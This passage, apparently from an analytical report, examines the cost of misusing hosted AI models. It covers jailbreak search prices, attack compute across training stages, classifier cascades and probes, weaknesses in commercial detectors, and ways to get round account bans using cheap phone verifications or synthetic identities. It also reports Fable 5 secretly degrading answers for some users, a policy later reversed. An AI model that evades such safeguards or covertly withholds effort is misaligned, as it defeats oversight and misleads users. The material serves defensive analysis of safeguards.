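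This bound depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tested. If it had tested ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound would have risen about tenfold with no change in any model. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak.

The figure also doesn't show whether well-defended models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to break. It is $14,200 in all twelve cases where the search failed, including biology on Grok and Gemini, although the price per attempt varies by model. It is also the same with or without the quick screen, which saved attackers roughly 80% to 90% on the weaker models. FAR.AI seems to have applied a single ceiling everywhere.

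FAR.AI describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, which holds if one divides $14,200 by the $58 average. Using the formula for both sides gives a gap of at least 69 to 139 times for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times for Gemini. That is still very large, and the real gap may be larger because $14,200 is a lower bound.

The bound applies only to someone who draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's pool. A skilled person using other methods might spend less. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that his team needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, plus usage fees.

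### Which attackers the prices fit

The formula assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, including the 67 techniques, the software that combines them, the test questions and the automated judge. Building these took a team of researchers, and two outside firms helped check the questions. A novice starting from nothing would need much more than $102 worth of resources, mostly time and skill. But building the tools is a fixed cost, like the search itself, so if someone released a similar toolkit, every later attacker would have costs close to FAR.AI's. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a given attacker would pay.

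FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. These are more powerful, but each requires its own search against the live model, and the group could not afford to run that for 1,500 candidates. The omission probably matters little for Grok and Gemini, which fixed candidates broke easily. The test is least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best in it, because, as Timm and colleagues note, fixed attacks tend to stall against the best-defended models and adaptive ones can get further.

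The formula leaves out account bans. Timm and colleagues do not mention them, so it is unclear whether any provider closed an account during the tests. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, so either the providers left its accounts open or the bans did not stop the work. A criminal sending the same prompts might get different treatment. Gleave considers bans a weak obstacle for now because people can easily open new accounts.

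The formula may overestimate the price for some attackers. Someone with a single question does not need a jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain, or 103 attempts to confirm it. Gleave thinks researchers may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since a targeted one could also do serious harm. But he adds that finding a new jailbreak for every question is usually much harder, which deters many attackers.

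The cost of finding a jailbreak does not show how useful it is to an attacker. FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant but not that they were correct, so a $102 jailbreak might produce wrong answers that sound confident. Developers also disagree about how much a jailbreak matters. Gleave says that one may treat it as an emergency while another replies that it is not on the roadmap. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common scale that would grade a jailbreak by the capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

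### Newer models

Prices like these go out of date quickly. The security company F5 (2026) ranked the models similarly in August, with Fable 5 the most secure and Grok 4.5 the least. Since then SpaceXAI has released Grok 4.7, which ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The July price for Grok 4.5 may therefore be a poor guide to the company's current model.

FAR.AI has promised to add new models as companies release them, but its July results do not cover Grok 4.7, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers Astra and Neon. In its tests of chemical weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success on Astra and 5.7% on Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts on Astra and 18 on Neon to get one answer. These figures help compare the effort needed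 for each model, but they do not give the price of a universal jailbreak.

### Measuring computation instead of dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models on their own computers, without filters or accounts. Their results therefore show how the models themselves tend to respond, which cannot be determined from FAR.AI's prices alone.

The unit of computation here is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. To generate one token (a word or piece of a word), a model performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers set by training. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to write 250 tokens. The total for an attack also includes the computation used by any other model that helps the attacker or judges the answers.

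The researchers gave each attack up to ten attempts per harmful request and stopped when one succeeded. They then plotted a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request so far. A steep curve means the model breaks after little computation. To compare curves, the researchers recorded how much computation an attack needed to reach 50% success, or infinity if it didn't reach 50% within ten attempts.

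The comparison covers three kinds of attack. Template attacks reuse fixed wordings, rewriting attacks use a second model to revise the request after each refusal, and gradient attacks use gradients computed from the target model's weights. Template attacks are the cheapest and the closest to what FAR.AI tested.

### What training added to the cost

Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters. Anyone can download the version saved after each stage of training, so researchers can see how each stage changed the cost of an attack. The table shows template attacks on 200 harmful requests.

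| Stage of training | Computation for 50% success | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.2 TFLOPs | 100% |
| Imitating example dialogues | 52.4 TFLOPs | 50% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 40.9 TFLOPs | 67% |
| Practicing tasks with checkable answers | 25.7 TFLOPs | 90% |

The first alignment stage, in which the model imitated example dialogues, made the attack almost six times as expensive. After the next two stages, the attack cost about half as much as it had after the first. Rewriting and gradient attacks followed the same pattern, with neither reaching 50% success after the first stage but both doing so after the later ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model only for correct answers can weaken its tendency to refuse. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case was less robust than the version after the first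 stage.

Training aimed directly at safety did not reliably increase the computation attackers needed either. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version that had received extra safety training. The computation needed for 50% success rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs for template attacks, or about 16%, and from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs for rewriting attacks. Gradient attacks became easier. They never reached 50% success on the original model, but they did on the safety-trained one, with 189 TFLOPs. This is probably because the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient attacks produce strings that no person would write.

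The gains were also uneven across subjects. On the safety-trained model, template attacks needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime, an attacker got more successes per unit of computation than on the original model, which the average across subjects does not show.

All these differences are tiny in dollar terms. A full run of template attacks on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics chip, or at most 18 seconds per request. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most half a cent. Doubling the computation would not deter anyone at that price, so the results show what training changes, not what an attacker can afford. With a hosted model, the provider supplies the computation and the attacker pays the provider's price.

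Results from small models may also understate how well training can protect a model from jailbreaks. Gleave says that the best companies' models have become hard to jailbreak even when his team tests them without external safeguards. On the other hand, Ehghaghi and colleagues did not include attacks designed around a particular model's defenses, and such attacks would probably have lowered the costs.

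Another of their experiments is relevant to hosted services because the search ran on a different model from the target. They developed gradient attacks on one small open model and tried them on a larger one, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The success rate reached 15% of requests, then leveled off despite further computation. Gleave has seen such transfers become less effective on commercial models as companies' training methods diverge. When a transfer works, the attacker can make all the failed attempts in private, and the provider sees only the finished jailbreak.

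## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

FAR.AI's prices don't show how much protection comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. Anthropic tested this in early 2025 by generating 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and sending them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. An attacker drawing prompts at random from this set would need about 23 attempts per answer with classifiers, compared with about 1.2 without.

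Anthropic chose strong attacks, so the 86% does not mean that the model answered most harmful requests. The test also left out adaptive attacks. Even so, it shows that a fairly secure service can contain a model whose refusals often fail under attack.

### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because each one starts from a constitution, a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. This kind of constitution is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the main model's character.

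Claude uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Anthropic translates samples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize forbidden content in unfamiliar wording. It adds harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false positives. It then trains a language model on all these labeled examples to score how likely new text is to be harmful.

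A developer can change such a classifier without retraining the main model. If a new attack appears or a rule turns out to be too broad, the developer rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. For its August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules, with advice from outside experts, to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

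The developer must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Comparing two classifiers is therefore fair only if they refuse equally often. In most of its experiments, Anthropic sets the threshold so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then counts the attacks that get through.

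### What a classifier reads

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The answer classifier scored the text while the model was still writing it, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. But neither classifier evaluated the request and answer together, and further testing revealed attacks in which the answer looked harmful only when read alongside the request.

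Anthropic's next design, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as in the earlier pair of classifiers. It cost about 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

A classifier can also read the main model's internal activity. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

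*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

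A probe that works in real time is harder to train because each training label covers the whole exchange, while the probe must score the answer before it is complete. An answer that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give similar paragraphs high scores wherever they appear. Anthropic changed the training to give the most weight to errors at the points where the probe's harm score is highest. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block.

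Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. But the two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone.

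### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the costly classifier

The second-generation system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses the probe to screen every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, to decide whether to block. Developers call this arrangement a cascade.

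Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it only passes exchanges on to the second stage. Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on would have been blocked. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a sensitive topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm.

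An invented example shows why a cascade saves so much. Suppose the first stage checks all traffic and adds 1% to the cost of running the main model. The second stage reads 5% of exchanges and adds 50% to the cost of each one it reads.

- First stage: 1% × 100% of traffic = 1%
- Second stage: 50% × 5% of traffic = 2.5%
- Total added cost: 3.5%

Running the second stage on all traffic would add 50%. The saving depends on the first stage passing on only a small share of traffic. If the first stage passed on 10%, the total would rise to 6%.

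The first stage must also use little compute, because it reads all the traffic. Anthropic's first cascade used a small language model instead of the probe. This model needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, but it still accounted for about 77% of the system's total compute. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that load.

### Comparing the two generations

The updated first-generation system used 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more often, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

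Anthropic opened a version of this system to the public for a week in February 2025 and invited people to break it. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

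For the second generation, Anthropic compared four systems:

| System | Computation, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
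| Production system (probe, then classifier) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The percentages in the computation column are relative to the computation used by the last-generation classifiers, not by Claude, so the match between the 3.5% here and the 3.5% in the invented example is a coincidence. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computation, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company's best-known claim, a 40-fold reduction, is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the last generation, the production system's reduction is about 29-fold.

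The savings in computation are much clearer than the reduction in refusals. The refusal percentages are shares of all production traffic. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. In the table, the last generation refused only 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

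A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rates are based on few cases, with 13 in 695,000 queries for the last generation and one in 198,000 for the production system. If the production system were no better than the last generation, we would expect three or four vulnerabilities in that many queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rates are also hard to compare because Anthropic changed half the questions and the rewards between rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The production system is probably more robust, but the table is weak evidence of how much more.

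Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one that got the system to answer all eight questions. The only vulnerability they found took its finder 30 hours, and it might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, which would be six of the eight questions.

A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that more determined experts would find. Nobody in Anthropic's program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty on the model's cybersecurity classifiers had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test. The company thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely,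 and aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means many blocked exchanges on a large service. Out of 100 million exchanges, the classifier would block 50,000. If only 100 of the 100 million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, the other 49,900 blocks would be mistakes, and only 0.2% of its blocks would be correct. That share would be lower if it missed some of the harmful exchanges.

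The classifier in this example wrongly blocks only about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but most of its blocks are still wrong because harmful exchanges are so rare. If there were 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, up to 20% of the blocks could be correct. Developers don't know the true number of harmful exchanges, because they can't count the attacks that nobody noticed.

Mistakes at this rate may be acceptable if a blocked user only has to rephrase a question. They would be much more serious if the company closed an account after a single flag, since at least 499 out of 500 closures would be wrong.

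The mistakes also affect some users much more than others. Suppose 1% of the exchanges concern chemistry or biology and all the blocks are among them. Then 5% of those exchanges would be blocked, a hundred times the average rate. A toxicologist might find the service unusable, even though users who ask only about other subjects would never be blocked.

### Subjects with no clear boundary

Toxicologists are hard for classifiers to accommodate because much of their work is dual-use, so the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could send the same request for help with either project, and even a better-trained classifier could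 not distinguish them using only the text.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made the margin wider than for any earlier model. In early launch data, the classifiers sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because each session may contain many exchanges, but it suggests that Fable 5's classifiers intervene far more often than the system in the table.

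A wide margin also gives the developer some protection against minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless. In a June 2026 case, for example, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's investigation found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

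The bypass therefore gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Judged by uplift alone, the change was not worthwhile, because it made the model somewhat less useful to programmers while denying attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

Wide margins also make it harder for outsiders to evaluate a model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

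A classifier offers no protection outside the subjects it covers. The classifiers in Anthropic's two papers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Chinese dating-app studio's requests would have passed them because they had nothing to do with weapons. Developers can write rules for more subjects, but rules work best where the dangerous content is specific and few ordinary users need it.

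### Commercial detectors

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may want its own filter, and several firms sell or give away general-purpose ones. Mariaccia and colleagues (2025), in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, tested such filters, including Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo and Meta's Prompt Guard. They ran the tests in January and February 2025 with CeSIA, a French AI safety organization.

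The researchers wrote 990 plain requests across 11 categories of harm. A third were harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. They also made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, so they could check whether a detector responded to the harm in a request or to the style of a jailbreak.

Many of the detectors responded to a request's style. Prompt Guard and another product, LLM Guard, caught 0% of plainly worded harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction. Some products flagged every request that used a known jailbreak format, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. An attacker could have got past a style-based detector at no cost by asking directly.

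General-purpose chat models did better with a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. In a preliminary test on 100 prompts, a vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that none of the five commercial systems they evaluated was good enough for high-stakes use. They recommend building detectors from strong general models, as Anthropic does.

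The comparison is somewhat unfair to the products. Firms designed some of them to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content in general, and may have made them lenient because customers dislike false positives. Running a second large model on every request would also roughly double the cost of the service, whereas Anthropic's cascade adds about 1%. The products and models are now almost two years old, and the researchers had no access to the classifiers that leading AI companies use internally. *BELLS-O* (2026), a successor to this benchmark, covers 33 systems from 17 developers, measures cost and delay, and ranks jailbreak detectors separately from content filters.

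In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues asked chat models whether a request was harmful and separately gave them the request itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior contradicted its verdict on about 30% of prompts, where it either answered a request it had labeled harmful or refused one it had labeled benign. For Mistral Large and Grok-2, the rate was more than half. These models could often recognize a harmful request that their training did not stop them from answering. In such cases, a developer can prevent the harm without further training by asking the model for a verdict first and blocking the requests it labels harmful.

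### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A service can tell users when a classifier flags their requests, or it can keep quiet. From its launch on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 notified users when it passed a request about biology or cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. For requests about building advanced AI models, the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), said that Fable 5 would give less effective answers with no sign visible to users. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. According to the system card, Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, although some press coverage described a secret switch to a weaker model.

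Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

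Secrecy does have some value against attackers. Attackers who see a block know that the attempt failed and that they should try another, but they may waste days on an answer that is quietly worse. Anthropic made a related point about its 2025 contest. An automated grader showed participants how well they were doing, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

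But the same secrecy harms people whom the classifier flags by mistake. At 0.03%, the hidden limits would affect 30,000 of every 100 million exchanges, including some with engineers who have no connection to a competing model. These engineers might build on bad advice without knowing it, whereas a visible block would let them rephrase the request, complain or use another service. Outsiders would also find it very hard to measure the false positive rate, because neither they nor the users could tell which answers the system had weakened.

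Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch, and a spokesperson apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff." *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company kept the restriction itself, partly for national security reasons. Flagged requests about frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, and the user receives a notice. According to the June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), software that uses the model through the main programming interface instead receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen automatic rerouting.

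## Account bans and identity checks

A classifier that catches one harmful request in 20 lets the other 19 through. But if the company bans attackers after their first blocked request, and they cannot open new accounts, the same classifier will stop almost any attacker who needs a hundred answers. Bans therefore work better when the harm takes many requests and banned users cannot easily return.

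### From a flag to a penalty

Companies have milder penalties than a ban. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a set of web pages about how the company enforces its rules, lists warnings, suspensions and terminations. A warning does almost no harm to an innocent user and may be enough for someone who unknowingly broke a rule. A suspension stops the activity while staff investigate. A ban does the most to stop an abuser, but also the most damage if the company has made a mistake.

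OpenAI flags possible misuse with automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools may detect a warning sign without identifying what the user intended, so reviewers can dismiss a flag, treat it as a violation or ask for a closer look. A small number of cases that suggest serious violence are investigated further, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and can be reported to the police.

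### Why a weak detector can be enough

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse even if their models remained easy to jailbreak. He imagined a small group who are not top experts and want a model's help to make a biological weapon. He assumed they would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take at least hundreds of requests.

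Greenblatt proposed removing the most relevant biology from the main model's training data and offering a second, closely monitored model to people who need that knowledge. Staff would read the 0.1% of requests that looked most suspicious. Suppose a skilled attacker disguises requests so well that each has only a 5% chance of landing in that 0.1%. If the weapon takes 100 requests, the chance that staff catch at least one is:

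1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Retries normally favor the attacker, but here they favor the company, because it only has to notice one of the attacker's 100 attempts.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on the number of requests. It falls to 23% if the attacker needs only 5 answers, and is 79% if they need 30. Greenblatt doubted that a few very good answers would contribute much to a weapon, but acknowledged that others might disagree. His assumption also becomes weaker as models improve, because a more capable model may solve in one answer what would have taken an older one a long conversation.

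A large number of attackers is also a problem. If 200 people try independently, and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets through. Stopping 199 of 200 fraudsters would be an excellent result, but one success with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Greenblatt proposed watching for early signs of trouble. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people suspected of building such weapons with the model, the company would have to shut the service down or make detection much more reliable.

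He was willing to accept far more misses in computer crime, where he expected models to do harm mainly by making hackers' labor cheaper. He roughly estimated that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 harmful requests through, which works out to $1,000 of damage per request.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same, independent chance of detection, which is unlikely. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting each request from half of the attackers and never detects the other half, perhaps because they have a jailbreak that works on the monitor as well as the model. The average is still 5%. Over 100 requests, the company will catch practically everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, or about 50% of attackers instead of the 99.4% the formula gives.

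A company cannot tell which of these situations it is in from the average detection rate. Greenblatt suggested a more direct test, in which a red team of biologists and language-model experts tries to make about 50 varied requests for dangerous help without getting caught. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being caught, the monitors would catch the team at least once in 92% of such tests. A red team that found a reliable way past the monitors would show that the 5% average was misleading. Greenblatt wanted several teams to try, since one team might miss a weakness that another would find.

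### Innocent users get flagged too

Honest users also become more likely to be flagged as they send more requests. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A company that automatically banned people after one flag would lose most of its heaviest users.

One remedy is to ban users only after three flags. About 8% of these innocent users would collect three, compared with 88% of attackers who send 100 requests with a 5% chance of detection each. However, an attacker would send about 60 requests on average before the third flag.

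The other remedy, and the one Greenblatt had in mind, is human review. If the monitored model received a million requests a day, staff would have 1,000 to read. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, or a full-time job for ten people. A company can afford this for a specialized biology service. Reviewing every conversation on a popular chatbot this way would take thousands of people, so companies also use cheaper automated steps.

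Strict enforcement can also drive honest customers away. A biology student who loses access to one model over a misunderstanding may prefer a competitor that rarely bans anyone, even at a higher price. Companies that sell models to scientists therefore have a commercial reason to be lenient.

### What it costs to come back

Greenblatt's 99.4% is the chance of catching an attacker once, which is the same as the chance of stopping the attacker only if getting caught ends the attempt. His proposal for biology assumed that a company could both ban and prosecute the person. He warned that bans might not work for computer crime, where companies might not check their users' identities.

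If the attacker can simply open another account, getting caught costs only the price of the new one. The extra cost per request is:

*price of an account* × *chance that a request costs the attacker the account*

If each request has a 5% chance of detection, an account lasts 20 requests on average. If a replacement account costs $5, bans add 25 cents to the cost of each request, so an attacker who needs 100 answers pays about $25 more.

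The hypothetical jailbreak search described earlier took just over 1,900 attempts and cost $96 in usage fees. If the attacker loses an account every 20 attempts, the search uses up about 96 accounts, which add $480 at $5 each. Bans then raise the total to $576, six times the original cost, but a novice with $2,000 in savings could still afford it.

Real accounts can be much cheaper than $5. Many websites text new users a code to tie each account to a genuine phone, but vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the vendors' prices daily. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of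 a verification was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls such costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Prices were much higher in Australia and Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. The table applies the prices to the 96 accounts in the invented search. Its last row uses the lowest price for a synthetic identity, a made-up person with enough supporting data to pass an identity check. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that these sell on dark web marketplaces from $200.

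| What the attacker must buy each time | Price | Added cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $25 |
| Australian phone verification | $3.24 | $311 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $473 |
| Synthetic identity | $200 | $19,200 |

An attacker would use a phone number from the cheapest country the service accepts, so the Japanese price matters only if the service rejects numbers from cheaper countries. The Cambridge averages also cover social networks, shops and dating apps, so an account with an AI company might cost more or less than the average.

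Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer had to pay for every failure at the average US price, a working account from the first vendor would cost about $1.24. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since platforms now reject many of the virtual numbers that vendors can buy in bulk. Numbers on physical SIM cards are harder to tell from an ordinary customer's, but vendors have to run large banks of phones to supply them.

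Governments can make it more expensive for banned users to return, without regulating AI, by restricting the trade in phone numbers used to register new accounts. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, which keep thousands of SIM cards for this purpose. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers, although vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

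### How identity checks change the price

At $200 per identity, the search in the table costs far more than the novice's savings. An identity check has this effect only if the company also limits how many accounts each person can have. Otherwise the attacker could buy one identity and use it 96 times. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expects that one aim of OpenAI's checks on business customers is to tie each developer to a single organization.

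The check must also be hard to fool. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of OnlyFake, a website that used AI to produce realistic images of identity documents for anyone. Such an image should not be enough for Anthropic, which rejects scans, screenshots and photos of photos. The company also sometimes requires a live selfie, which makes it harder for someone with only a stolen or forged document to pass.

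Sellers have responded by recruiting real people. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes Chinese sellers who offer synthetic documents and stand-ins to hold verified Claude accounts. *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (Life.ru, 2026) reports a gray market in Russia that uses the documents of citizens of other former Soviet countries. Hiring a person for each account is harder to automate than buying a phone number, so the price should rise more steeply for an attacker who needs many accounts.

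Buyers in these markets also risk losing their money. Белый (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, found Russians overpaying for Claude accounts that might not work. Sellers who take the money and deliver nothing raise the average cost of a working account, and their buyers can't easily complain to Anthropic.

Most customers in this market may have no harmful purpose. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or China, so a programmer in either country may buy a verified account just to write ordinary software. Regional restrictions thus give sellers of verified accounts many paying customers, and an attacker can buy from the same sellers. The trade is older than AI chatbots. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found one shop offering Google advertising accounts for a few pounds to €300, and another selling TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name registration.

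Identity checks do little against a business that rarely gets caught. The Chinese dating-app studio sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. If it had lost an account every 100,000 messages, it would have needed 24 accounts. Even at $200 each, they would have cost $4,800, or about a fifth of a cent per message. To deter such a studio, an AI company would have to detect the studio's accounts sooner and make them more expensive.

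### Verified access for legitimate experts

A company can also offer more than its standard service to people who pass an identity check. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives security researchers models that refuse less of their work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants must pass an identity process that includes a government ID check. Participants who later fail to meet the security requirements keep ChatGPT but return to standard access.

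Under this arrangement, being strict with everyone else does less harm, because testers whose work looks like an attack can do it through the program. Members also have more to lose from a ban, because a new phone number will get them back into ChatGPT, but rejoining the program requires a new identity.

The same feature makes verified accounts attractive to thieves. A criminal who takes one over gets a more permissive model, and any misuse is recorded under someone else's name. OpenAI therefore made stronger login security compulsory from June 1, 2026 for individual members who use its most capable and permissive cyber models, so that a stolen password alone no longer opens their accounts. It later required individual members to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the owner is present, and gave existing members until October 1 to get one.

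### Stolen credentials

Bans work badly against attackers who use stolen credentials. The company can revoke a credential, but the attacker loses nothing they paid for and can move on to the next one. The victim may lose a service that their business relies on. A company that sees suspicious requests from a large, long-standing customer also has good reason to hesitate before banning the account, because most of its traffic is legitimate.

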